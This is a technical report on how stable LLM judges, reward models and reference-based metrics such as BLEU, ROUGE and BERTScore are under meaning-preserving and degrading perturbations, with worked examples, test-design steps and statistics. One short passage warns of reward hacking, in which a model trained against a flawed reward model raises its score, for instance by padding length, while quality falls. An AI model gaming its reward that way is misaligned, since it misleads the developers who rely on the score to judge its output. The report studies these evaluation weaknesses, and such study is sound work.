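# How stable automatic scores of generated text are under perturbation: LLM judges, reward models and reference-based metrics

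## The three kinds of automatic score and what it means for one to be robust

Developers of language models need to know how good the models' summaries, translations, plain-language medical abstracts and conversational replies are. Human readers are the most trusted judges, but they are slow and expensive. Lin (2004) noted in *ROUGE* that having people grade the content and a few linguistic qualities of summaries, at the scale of one research competition, would take more than 3,000 hours. Developers therefore rely on programs that score text, and three kinds are common. A reference-based metric compares the text with one or more texts that people accept as correct. A reward model is a neural network that has learned to score a response's quality, usually from people's choices between pairs of responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a text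 or choose between two.

An automatic score may look sensible on average and still react to the wrong things. Researchers look for such faults with perturbation tests. A perturbation is a deliberate, known change to a text or to what the evaluator receives with it. Because testers know what they changed, they also know what should happen to the score. A change that preserves the meaning should not affect the score, and a change that makes the text worse should lower it.

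Suppose the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure". One system writes "This medicine reduces blood pressure", which means the same. Another writes "The drug raises blood pressure", which is false and could harm a patient. An evaluator should score the first well above the second, but whether it does depends on how it computes the score.

### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics count the words a candidate text shares with the reference. The false sentence shares four of its five words and the true one shares two. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All three sentences have five words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal, at 0.80 for the false sentence and 0.40 for the true one.

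BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed for machine translation, extends this count to n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. It clips repeated words. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate that consists of "the" seven times would have a precision of 7/7; BLEU gives credit for only as many as the reference contains, so the figure is 2/7. It then takes the geometric mean of the precisions $p_n$ for runs of one to four words and multiplies by a brevity penalty $BP$:

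$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the candidate texts and $r$ is the total length of the references. Without the penalty, the two-word candidate "of the" would have perfect precision against almost any English reference.

Lin's ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, rather than precision. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both. Both allow gaps between the words. Lin introduced these variants because n-gram matching can miss differences in word order. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman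 kill police" get the same score on two-word sequences, since each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.50.

Text simplification needs a metric such as SARI, which compares the output with the source as well as the reference, because a simplifier is supposed to change its input. SARI computes an F1 for the words the system kept, one for those it deleted and one for those it added, and averages the three on a scale from 0 to 100. SARI and BLEU can rank the same outputs in opposite orders. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) reports both metrics on 37 medical abstracts. The unchanged source scored 20.53 on BLEU, about twice the simplifier's 10.43, but only 12.03 on SARI, compared with the simplifier's 42.33.

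SARI still matches words, though. Take "The drug attenuates blood pressure" as the source. The false output keeps the right four words, deletes the right one and errs only in what it adds. Worked out by hand, the scores for the two sentences are these:

| Measure | "This medicine reduces blood pressure" (true) | "The drug raises blood pressure" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single words | 0.40 | 0.80 |
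| Precision on two-word runs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| BLEU, runs of one to four words | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-S | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| SARI, single words only | 39 | 67 |

Every measure that gives the two sentences different scores ranks the false one above the paraphrase. Full BLEU gives both zero because neither shares a run of three words with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any count in it is zero. A more sophisticated way of counting the same words does not help here, because the error is in one word and the paraphrase changed three.

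### Comparing words by their embeddings

BERTScore was an attempt to repair exactly this. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network computes for a word; in a contextual embedding the vector also depends on the surrounding sentence. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced the exact match with the cosine similarity of two such vectors. The metric compares each word of the reference with every word of the candidate and keeps the best match, and recall is the average of those best matches:

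$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le j\le k}\ \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are the vectors of the reference's $m$ words and $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are those of the candidate's $k$ words. Precision swaps the roles of the two texts, and F1 combines precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues motivated the design with an example much like the blood-pressure one. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

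With embeddings, the true paraphrase scores much higher, because "medicine" lies close to "drug" and "reduces" close to "lowers". But "raises" probably lies close to "lowers" too, because these networks learn largely by predicting hidden words from their context, and both verbs fit the gap in "The drug ___ blood pressure". Averaging the word matches makes the problem worse. Suppose identical words match at 1 and each of the paraphrase's three substitutions matches at 0.9. The paraphrase then averages 0.94, and the false sentence scores higher if the similarity of "raises" to "lowers" is above 0.7.

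Embeddings may place a sentence close to its negation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, gives the example of "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the Czech for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work". The same paper also criticises word-overlap metrics, which typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug" when the reference is "The cat sat on a mat", although the second is closer in meaning.

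Zhang and colleagues tested whether metrics can tell real paraphrases from sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured the probability that a real paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance level. BLEU reached 0.527, ROUGE-L 0.536 and the best version of BERTScore 0.693, which means that even BERTScore gets about three in ten comparisons wrong.

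Raw BERTScore values are also hard to interpret, because they can in theory run from −1 to 1 but in practice fall in a narrow band. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) discuss a team that distrusted the metric because a nonsensical output had scored 0.74. They reply that 0.74 may be an ordinary score for bad text. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling that sets the average score of random sentence pairs to zero, which makes scores easier to read without changing any ranking. The narrow band is still a problem for anyone who treats a high score as evidence that a system works. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that try to recover language from brain recordings, fixed outputs that did not use the recording still obtained non-trivial BERTScores.

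### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with no reference text involved. Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions and train it further on human verdicts. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, describe two training objectives. If people gave each response a score, the model can learn to predict it by minimising the squared error. More often people only said which of two responses they preferred, and then the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry objective, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Training maximises

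$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88, which stands for an 88% chance that a person would prefer the first response.

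The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the result. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

How a reward model scores the two blood-pressure sentences depends heavily on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a summary of a trial and includes the abstract, the input shows which sentence is correct. If the prompt is "What does this drug do?", the input lacks that information, and the model has little basis for choosing between two fluent five-word answers. Even with the abstract, the score is only as good as the preferences used to train the model. Wu and colleagues point out that training sets are usually small, because human judgment is expensive, and may contain accidental regularities, such as people choosing the longer response more often. A network can fit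 many such pairs without learning much about a single reversed verb. It may also have learned to score "lowers" above "reduces", a preference no annotator meant to express.

### LLM judges

The third kind, the LLM judge, needs no training of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard description of the method. In single-answer grading, also called pointwise scoring, the judge receives one output and returns a score, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt can include a reference answer in either case.

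Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems multiply, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Grading each response singly requires fewer, but Zheng and colleagues (2023) expected single grades to miss small differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. Later experiments found weaknesses in pairwise comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had open-source judges assess how well responses followed instructions, then made some responses more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Pairwise verdicts flipped more often than single scores did. When responses were designed to be equal in quality, the judges often gave them identical single scores but still tended to reject a tie in the pairwise format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both since superseded. Their single scores for two sets of responses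 differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. Yet in the pairwise format the same models kept naming winners, and the winners often changed from run to run. These findings don't contradict the 2023 expectation, which concerned a change of judge model, but they suggest that a forced choice can produce a verdict where there is no preference.

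A judge given a reference answer can check a response against it instead of having to know the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution in the prompt, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve such problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading had misled it. The model is old and the sample is tiny, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age or the sample size.

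For the blood-pressure pair, access to the reference matters more than the judge's general ability. If the prompt includes "The drug lowers blood pressure", a strong current model should find the contradiction. Without the reference or a source document, even the strongest judge can't identify the error, because some drugs do raise blood pressure. The pairwise format adds another problem, because the correct verdict between the reference and its faithful paraphrase is a tie, and judges in the 2025 experiments were reluctant to declare ties.

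### Invariance and sensitivity

A robust evaluator is both invariant and sensitive. It is invariant if it keeps the same score, or the same ranking of two texts, when a perturbation preserves the meaning. It is sensitive if it lowers the score when a perturbation degrades the text, ideally in proportion to the damage. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) builds its basic tests on this distinction. The verdict should flip when a response is rewritten to violate the grading criteria, but not when the response is paraphrased or its layout is changed.

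A robust metric needs both invariance to harmless changes and sensitivity to errors. A metric that returns 0.8 for every text is perfectly invariant but useless. One that returns 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for anything else penalizes every error, but it also penalizes every harmless synonym.

Wu and colleagues define invariance for a reward model as $RM(x,y)\approx RM(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$, where the tilde marks the altered versions, and call it complementary to sensitivity. Their own tests mostly use a weaker requirement, that the ranking of two responses stay the same when both are altered in the same way. Few edits are perfectly neutral. Wrapping a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses are wrapped, the style of each worsens equally, so their order should not change.

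Whether a change is neutral also depends on the task. In one audit with *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing LLM judges (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), the planning software left length changes out of the invariance tests because depth of response was listed as a merit in the grading criteria.

Improving a metric on one of these two demands usually makes it worse on the other. A metric with matching loose enough to count "reduces" as "lowers" may also accept "raises". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrated the effect on programs that classify images of handwritten digits. Defences that made the programs insensitive to small pixel changes also made them insensitive to changes that turned one digit into another, and an attack on this weakness could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. This happened because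 the designers had defined "a small change" by a simple measure that did not match what people see as the same digit, a problem that also applies to text, despite its differences from images.

Hassell and colleagues measured both properties in three judges. MT-Bench consists of conversations graded from 1 to 10, and GSM8K consists of maths answers marked right or wrong. Each range below covers the results for perturbations written by two models.

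| Judge | MT-Bench: verdict changed though meaning was kept | MT-Bench: degradations detected | GSM8K: verdict changed though meaning was kept | GSM8K: degradations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |

On MT-Bench, the smallest model, Gemma, was the most invariant judge, meaning its scores changed least when an edit left the quality of the text the same. It was also the least sensitive to real changes in quality. A metric that always returns 0.8 would show the same pattern in its extreme form. A test of invariance alone would have ranked Gemma first. On GSM8K, however, Gemma came last on both invariance and sensitivity. The trade-off between the two therefore applies when a designer adjusts a given evaluator,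 while a more capable evaluator can be better at both.

### Why agreement with human ratings does not settle it

Researchers usually validate a metric by showing that its scores correlate with people's. One problem is that averaging can hide errors on individual texts. Papineni and colleagues said that BLEU has to match human judgment only over a whole test corpus. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points on a single sentence if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but such accidents cancel out in comparisons between systems as long as the metric treats all of them alike. On German-to-English translations from 2018, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.971 for whole systems and 0.415 for individual sentences. These are different correlation coefficients, so the gap is not exact, but a user who wants to know whether one particular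 summary is safe needs a metric that agrees with people on individual texts.

A second problem is that human ratings cover only the texts that systems happened to produce. If few of those texts are fluent and correct except for one reversed verb, a metric that can't detect reversed verbs will correlate with the ratings almost as well as one that can. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the correct labels 98% of the time but missed between a third and a half of the planted degradations. The test itself may account for some of those misses, since the detection rate rose by 19 points when a different model wrote the degradations, but even the higher rate is far below what 98% accuracy would suggest.

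An LLM judge can also match human preferences often and still be inconsistent. In 2023, GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They had made the test hard on purpose, using pairs of answers so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart.

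### When the score chooses the text

Errors that are rare when a score is only reported become common when the score decides which text is kept. Suppose an evaluator inflates the score of one bad output in a hundred. If a system generates 100 bad outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has an inflated score is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and an output with an inflated score will probably be the one kept. Drawing more candidates, which is meant to improve quality, makes this error more likely.

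A score needs to be more robust when it is used for training, because the model that generates the text changes in response to it. Wu and colleagues warn that any accidental regularity in a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which rewards rise while quality falls. If length earns reward, the outputs grow longer, and soon they no longer resemble the texts on which the score's agreement with people was measured. Papineni's defence of BLEU also fails here. Scoring errors cancel out when they affect the compared systems equally often, but training pushes a system towards the errors that raise its score. Developers can also train a model directly on a reference-based metric such as BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues note is differentiable. If a model trained that way on medical summaries wrote "raises" instead of "lowers", its score would drop only slightly.

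## Building a perturbation test and reading its result

The result of a perturbation test depends on the change as much as on the evaluator. Suppose a hospital uses an LLM judge to grade plain-language summaries of drug trials from 1 to 10, and its staff want to know whether the judge catches reversed findings. They would take these steps:

1. Choose the criterion. Here it is factual accuracy, so readability and length should stay the same.
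2. Write the change. A program replaces verbs with their opposites, such as "lowers" with "raises".
3. Set the severity. The program alters 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences in a summary.
4. Check the change. Someone confirms that each altered sentence now contradicts the trial and still reads naturally.
5. Fix the expected response. The grade should fall, and it should fall further at 50% than at 10%.
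6. Run the judge on the original and the altered summaries, several times each, with the same prompt and settings.
7. Compute a statistic from the two sets of grades.

Software such as *Judge Reliability Harness* automates much of this sequence, but people still have to judge severity and the expected response. Severity measures how much of a text changed, not how much harm the change did. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) damaged multi-step plans for software agents and defined severity as the share of steps edited, separate from the risk of carrying out the plan. In the hospital's test, one reversed verb in the main conclusion could hurt a patient, while three in the background section might not matter.

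The tester has to be able to defend the expected response, because it is a claim about quality. Kanda and colleagues expect a score of $1-p$ when a fraction $p$ of the steps is missing, so 0.7 at 30% severity. They expect no change when the steps are reworded without changing their content. Merging neighbouring steps keeps most of the content, but they still expect $1-p$ because each step in these plans should call exactly one tool. The same merger would probably be harmless in a cooking recipe.

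In pairwise comparison, a degrading edit may have no definite expected effect on the verdict. If answer A is far better than answer B, A can lose a paragraph and still deserve to win. Hassell and colleagues therefore use degrading perturbations only with judges that grade one output at a time, and they skip outputs that already have the lowest grade. The result also depends on how much score change the test tolerates. In their demonstration on a ten-point scale, a one-point shift after a harmless edit still counted as "unchanged", while any decrease after a harmful edit counted as detection. A judge that takes off one point for every edit would pass both tests.

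### Testing one criterion at a time

The practice of aiming each change at a single criterion goes back to *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021). At the time, developers mostly validated a metric by correlating it with human ratings of overall quality. Sai and colleagues analysed human ratings that other teams had published for six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and turning structured data into sentences. Ratings on different criteria, such as fluency and coverage, were often only weakly related, so one number can't represent them all. The metrics also correlated poorly with ratings on the individual criteria. Of 271 correlations between a metric and human ratings on one criterion, 228 were below 0.3 and only two were above 0.5.

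Sai and colleagues borrowed their alternative from CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software with families of simple examples. They wrote 34 templates covering 18 criteria. Jumbling the words damages fluency. Turning "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday" damages a translation's adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content it conveys. Answering "I need to book a taxi" with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" damages a chatbot's score for listening. Other templates, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours", should not change the score. The team applied the templates to human-written reference texts and dropped any sentence that a template could not change, such as one without names when the template swaps names.

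To set the expected drop, 15 annotators with a background in language processing gave each template a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). One minus the average penalty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, became the human score of the altered text. The deviation of a metric from human judgment is then

$$s=\big(h(\hat p)-h(p)\big)-\big(f(\hat p)-f(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original text, $\hat p$ the altered one, $h$ the human score and $f$ the metric's score. If the annotators' average penalty is 8, the human score falls from 1 to 0.2. If the metric falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the deviation is $-0.80+0.10=-0.70$, which means that the metric reacted far too little. A positive value would mean that it overreacted.

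The annotators judged templates, not individual sentences, so a negation in a trivial remark carries the same penalty as one in a medical warning. They agreed fairly well on which templates were serious. When the researchers randomly split the annotators into two groups, the groups' average penalties had a rank correlation of 0.79. The formula also disadvantages metrics such as BERTScore, whose scores fall in a narrow range. Unless the rescaling widens that range, such a metric can score every damaged text below its original and still show a large deviation.

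The study covered 25 metrics. BERTScore and two other neural metrics, BLEURT and MoverScore, were among the best by correlation with human ratings, but their scores changed far less than people's did in response to negations, antonyms, and changed names or numbers in translations. No dialogue metric scored generic replies properly. BLEURT and MoverScore handled jumbled words well, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore was better than BLEURT at accepting a number written out as a word. A developer could not have learned from an overall correlation which metric to use for which purpose.

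A template may damage more than the criterion its author had in mind. *DELTASCORE* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) used perturbations to grade stories directly. It measured how much a change lowered the probability a language model assigned to a story, on the reasoning that typos should hurt a fluent story more than a clumsy one. If each change affected only its intended criterion, the drop caused by typos should have tracked human ratings of fluency best, and each other change should have best tracked its own criterion. This did not happen consistently, and shuffling all the words tracked several criteria well. *DELTASCORE* uses perturbations differently from a checklist, so its results do not refute the checklists, but testers should treat a label such as "coherence" as a hypothesis about what the change damages.

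### Rules or a language model

Sai's templates were mostly mechanical edits, though a small language model sometimes filled in a word. A rule makes the same edit every time, and a program can count exactly how much it changed. But the errors look artificial. Current language models don't often write sentences like "We badminton every evening play", so an evaluator's score for that sentence is poor evidence of how it will score the errors that occur in use.

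Language models can write more natural errors, and newer tests rely on them heavily. A model writes 19 of the 23 kinds of change in Hassell and colleagues' catalogue, and rules make the other four. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo plant errors in its own answers, in 22 categories that ranged from wrong units to ignoring a requested format. Sometimes the model made the wrong kind of error or described one that it had not put into the text, so students compared every altered answer with the original and marked it as valid, invalid or not deserving a penalty. The finished set had 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmlessly altered ones. The five LLM judges tested, all since superseded, missed more than half of the damage on average. Some judges described the error in their explanation but left the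 score unchanged, so a tester who reads only the explanations could overestimate a judge's sensitivity.

Programs and human readers catch different failures in altered text. A program can verify that a 30% change to a ten-step plan altered exactly three steps. When Kanda and colleagues had GPT-4o alter plans, 17.7% of its first attempts at deletion, 27.5% at merging and 44.7% at rewording failed such tests. Retries with other models reduced the failure rates to 1.3% or less. Counting can't establish that a reworded step still means the same, so the team also read 90 altered plans and found 89 acceptable. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), annotators checking altered research reports saw the two versions side by side with the edits highlighted, and could mark a change as ambiguous. The validation also included a check that the original did not already contain the planted kind of failure at the same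 spot.

Changes meant to preserve meaning also need checking. Leiter and colleagues found that existing automatic attacks on text often changed a sentence's meaning, so a lower score may have been correct. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students rated 500 pairs to check whether model-written changes to length or tone had damaged an answer's facts, logic or completeness.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a false result caused by a silent failure in generating the test items. A language model wrote false answers to pair with true ones, so that Ballı could test how well judges picked the true answer in different languages. One judge's accuracy appeared to fall by 32 points between languages. The apparent drop persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a follow-up experiment that used a different model to write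 the answers seemed to confirm it. More data could not have exposed the mistake, since every new item came from the same faulty process. Ballı argues that a program can check each item when the changes are made by rule, but that model-written false answers allow no such mechanical check.

Even valid changes vary in difficulty. Hassell and colleagues ran the same tests with changes written by Qwen 3.8 Max and again with changes written by Kimi K3. The flip rate under harmless changes differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the detection rate for harmful changes differed by 7.5 points. A judge's detection rate, such as 65%, therefore depends on the source of the errors as well as on the judge.

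### Labelling by degradation

Damaging a good text also removes the need for human labels. In *BabelJudge* (2026), KC takes a reference answer from a multilingual collection, damages a copy and labels the original as the better one. Five rules damage the copy by cutting the final sentences, reordering sentences, altering numbers, removing names, or repeating sentences so that the worse answer is also the longer one. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

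Labeling the changed text as worse is correct only if the change makes it worse. Altering numbers does nothing to an answer without numbers, and a one-sentence answer can't be reordered. Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so a rule that finds names by their capitals needs another cue in those scripts. If items that the change left identical stay in the test, the judge has to choose between two copies of the same text, and any answer except a tie is a guess. Cutting the last sentences of an answer can even improve it if they were padding.

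Information is hard to delete cleanly from a text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from notes of medical consultations to test whether judges would notice the omission. In the original notes, 32% of the candidate facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most failures occurred because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

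A perturbation test also assumes that the original text is good. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This may not matter much for a test of ranking, because damage still makes a flawed text worse, as Doddapaneni and colleagues argue for their own test. But if the judge's task is to flag faulty notes, flaws in the originals make the measured false-alarm rate unreliable, because a judge that objects to an undamaged note may well be right. Fox and colleagues therefore repaired the notes before building pairs from them.

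In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in source passages, had models answer from the altered version, and asked judges to check the answers against the originals. Of 300 records, 275 met all five conditions for validating the planted claim. The labels recorded only that claim, but the judges were told to look for any error, and they flagged some answers that did not repeat it. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. The answers had other errors, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

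### Accuracy drops and flip rates

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. After a harmless rewording, five correct verdicts turn wrong and five wrong ones turn right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the accuracy drop is zero, but the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changed, is 10%. The accuracy drop measures only the net change in errors, so the flip rate is needed to tell whether an individual verdict is reliable.

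A flip rate needs a baseline, because an LLM judge may give different verdicts on an unchanged text from one run to the next. When Hassell and colleagues reordered the grading criteria, 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts changed, compared with 4.0% when they reran it. A judge with a low baseline can still be sensitive to perturbation. On pairs of answers to search questions, Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts when rerun, but between 13.8% and 16.0% after meaning-preserving changes.

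When a perturbation makes a text worse, the direction of the flip matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of grading criteria, a small model wrote one reply that met a criterion and one that violated it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged each separately. Over 493 valid pairs, the judge passed the good reply and failed the bad one in 37.7% of cases, gave both the same verdict in 39.6%, and failed the good reply and passed the bad one in 22.7%. The total flip rate of 60.4% would look like respectable sensitivity, but more than a third of those flips were in the wrong direction.

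### Ranking accuracy and ties

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the original above the degraded text. The misranking rate is the share in which it scores the degraded text higher. The two add up to 100% only if there are no ties. If the original wins 10 of 20 pairs, loses 2 and ties 8, ranking accuracy is 50% when a tie counts as a failure, 70% when it counts as half a success, and 83% when ties are left out. The misranking rate is 10%, which makes the evaluator look excellent even though it failed to separate the two texts in 8 of the 20 pairs.

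*Euston* (2026) shows how much the treatment of ties can change a score. A model trained to recognise corrupted mathematical statements gave different verdicts to the two statements in only 41% of 200 pairs, and it was right in 84.1% of those. Its score over all pairs was 64.0% with ties counted as half, and would be about 34% with ties counted as failures. The choice of rule should depend on the expected response, so that a tie with the original counts as a miss for a damaged copy and as correct for a faithful paraphrase.

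### Slopes and rank correlations

When a test has several severities, a slope can summarise how fast the score falls. Kanda and colleagues average the slopes of the two intervals between 10%, 30% and 50%:

$$\Delta=\frac12\left[\frac{\bar s(10\%)-\bar s(30\%)}{0.20}+\frac{\bar s(30\%)-\bar s(50\%)}{0.20}\right]=2.5\,\big[\bar s(10\%)-\bar s(50\%)\big]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the mean score at a given severity. The score at 30% cancels, so the paper also reports the two intervals separately. A slope of 0.60 means the score falls by 0.06 for each additional 10% of the text that changes.

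A rank correlation such as Kendall's τ uses only the order of the scores. It takes every pair of severities, counts the pairs in which the score rises with severity, subtracts those in which it falls, and divides by the number of pairs. A metric that always falls as severity rises gets −1, the ideal result here. These invented metrics show what the two statistics leave out:

| Metric | Unchanged text | 10% | 30% | 50% | Average slope | Kendall's τ |
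|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −1 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −1 |
| C | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.005 | −1 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Metrics A and B have the same average slope, but most of A's drop occurs between 10% and 30%, and its score changes little between 30% and 50%. Its two interval slopes are 1.0 and 0.2, while B's are both 0.6. Metric C has a perfect rank correlation, but no user would notice a difference of 0.002. Metric D falls sharply with any damage, but its slope and τ are both zero because neither is calculated using the score of the unchanged text. With only three severities, a perfect correlation isn't strong evidence of a trend, because three different scores can fall in six orders and random numbers would produce the ideal order one time in six.

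### Paired discrimination

A judge that looks for faults can catch many of them by flagging a lot of text. Suppose it flags 60 of 100 faulty outputs and also 50 of the 100 clean outputs that the testers altered to make them. Paired discrimination is the difference between the two rates, $0.60-0.50=0.10$. The 60% catch rate alone would make the judge look moderately useful. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the difference as its main measure because a judge that flags everything catches every fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found a judge with catch rates of 34% to 76% on kinds of fault that left no trace in the text it received.

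Readers need the flag rates on faulty and clean outputs as well as the difference between them, because very different judges can have the same difference. A judge that flags 60% of faulty outputs and 50% of clean ones has a paired discrimination of 0.10, and so does one that flags 10% of faulty outputs and no clean ones. An engineer using the first judge would waste much of the day on clean outputs. The second judge misses nine faults in ten, but every output it flags is faulty.

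Authors also use the name "paired discrimination" for different quantities. Fox and colleagues use it for the share of pairs in which the faulty text gets the lower score, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level. For the judge that flags 60% of faulty texts and 50% of clean ones, this gives 0.55. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models question false assumptions in a request, uses the share of pairs in which the model passes the clean version and flags the faulty one. For the same judge, this share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how often it flags both texts in a pair. In this report, paired discrimination always means the difference between the two flag rates.

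### Samples of ten or twenty

Many tests have only 10 or 20 items for each kind of change, because checking them takes time. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ items is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that such intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

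$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Damaged outputs detected | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71–109% | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% |

The usual formula for a flip rate's confidence interval can give limits above 100%, and the interval has zero width when the test finds no flips. If a judge has no flips in 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true flip rate runs from 0% to 16%.

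To compare accuracy before and after a perturbation, a tester can use McNemar's exact test, which counts only the verdicts that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It tests whether the changes favor one direction more than chance would explain. Five changes in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. In a sample of ten, at least six verdicts therefore have to change for the result to reach the customary 5% level. If one verdict changes in the opposite direction, eight have to change in the main direction to reach that level.

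These calculations assume the items are independent. Twenty altered versions of two original texts count as closer to two independent items than to twenty, because versions of the same text tend to be easy or hard together. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also failed in small samples.

### How chosen weights shape a verdict

Several statistics are awkward to report, and it is tempting to merge them into one. KC does this with a reliability score for each language:

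$$R=(0.6\,a+0.4\,k)\,(1-0.8\,|d|)\,\big(1-0.7\max(0,\,2v-1)\big)$$

In this formula, $a$ is accuracy excluding ties, and $k$ is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. The position gap $d$ is the original's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. The last term, $v$, is the share of verdicts in which the judge prefers an answer padded with repeated sentences. KC recommends deploying a judge only if its score is at least 0.65.

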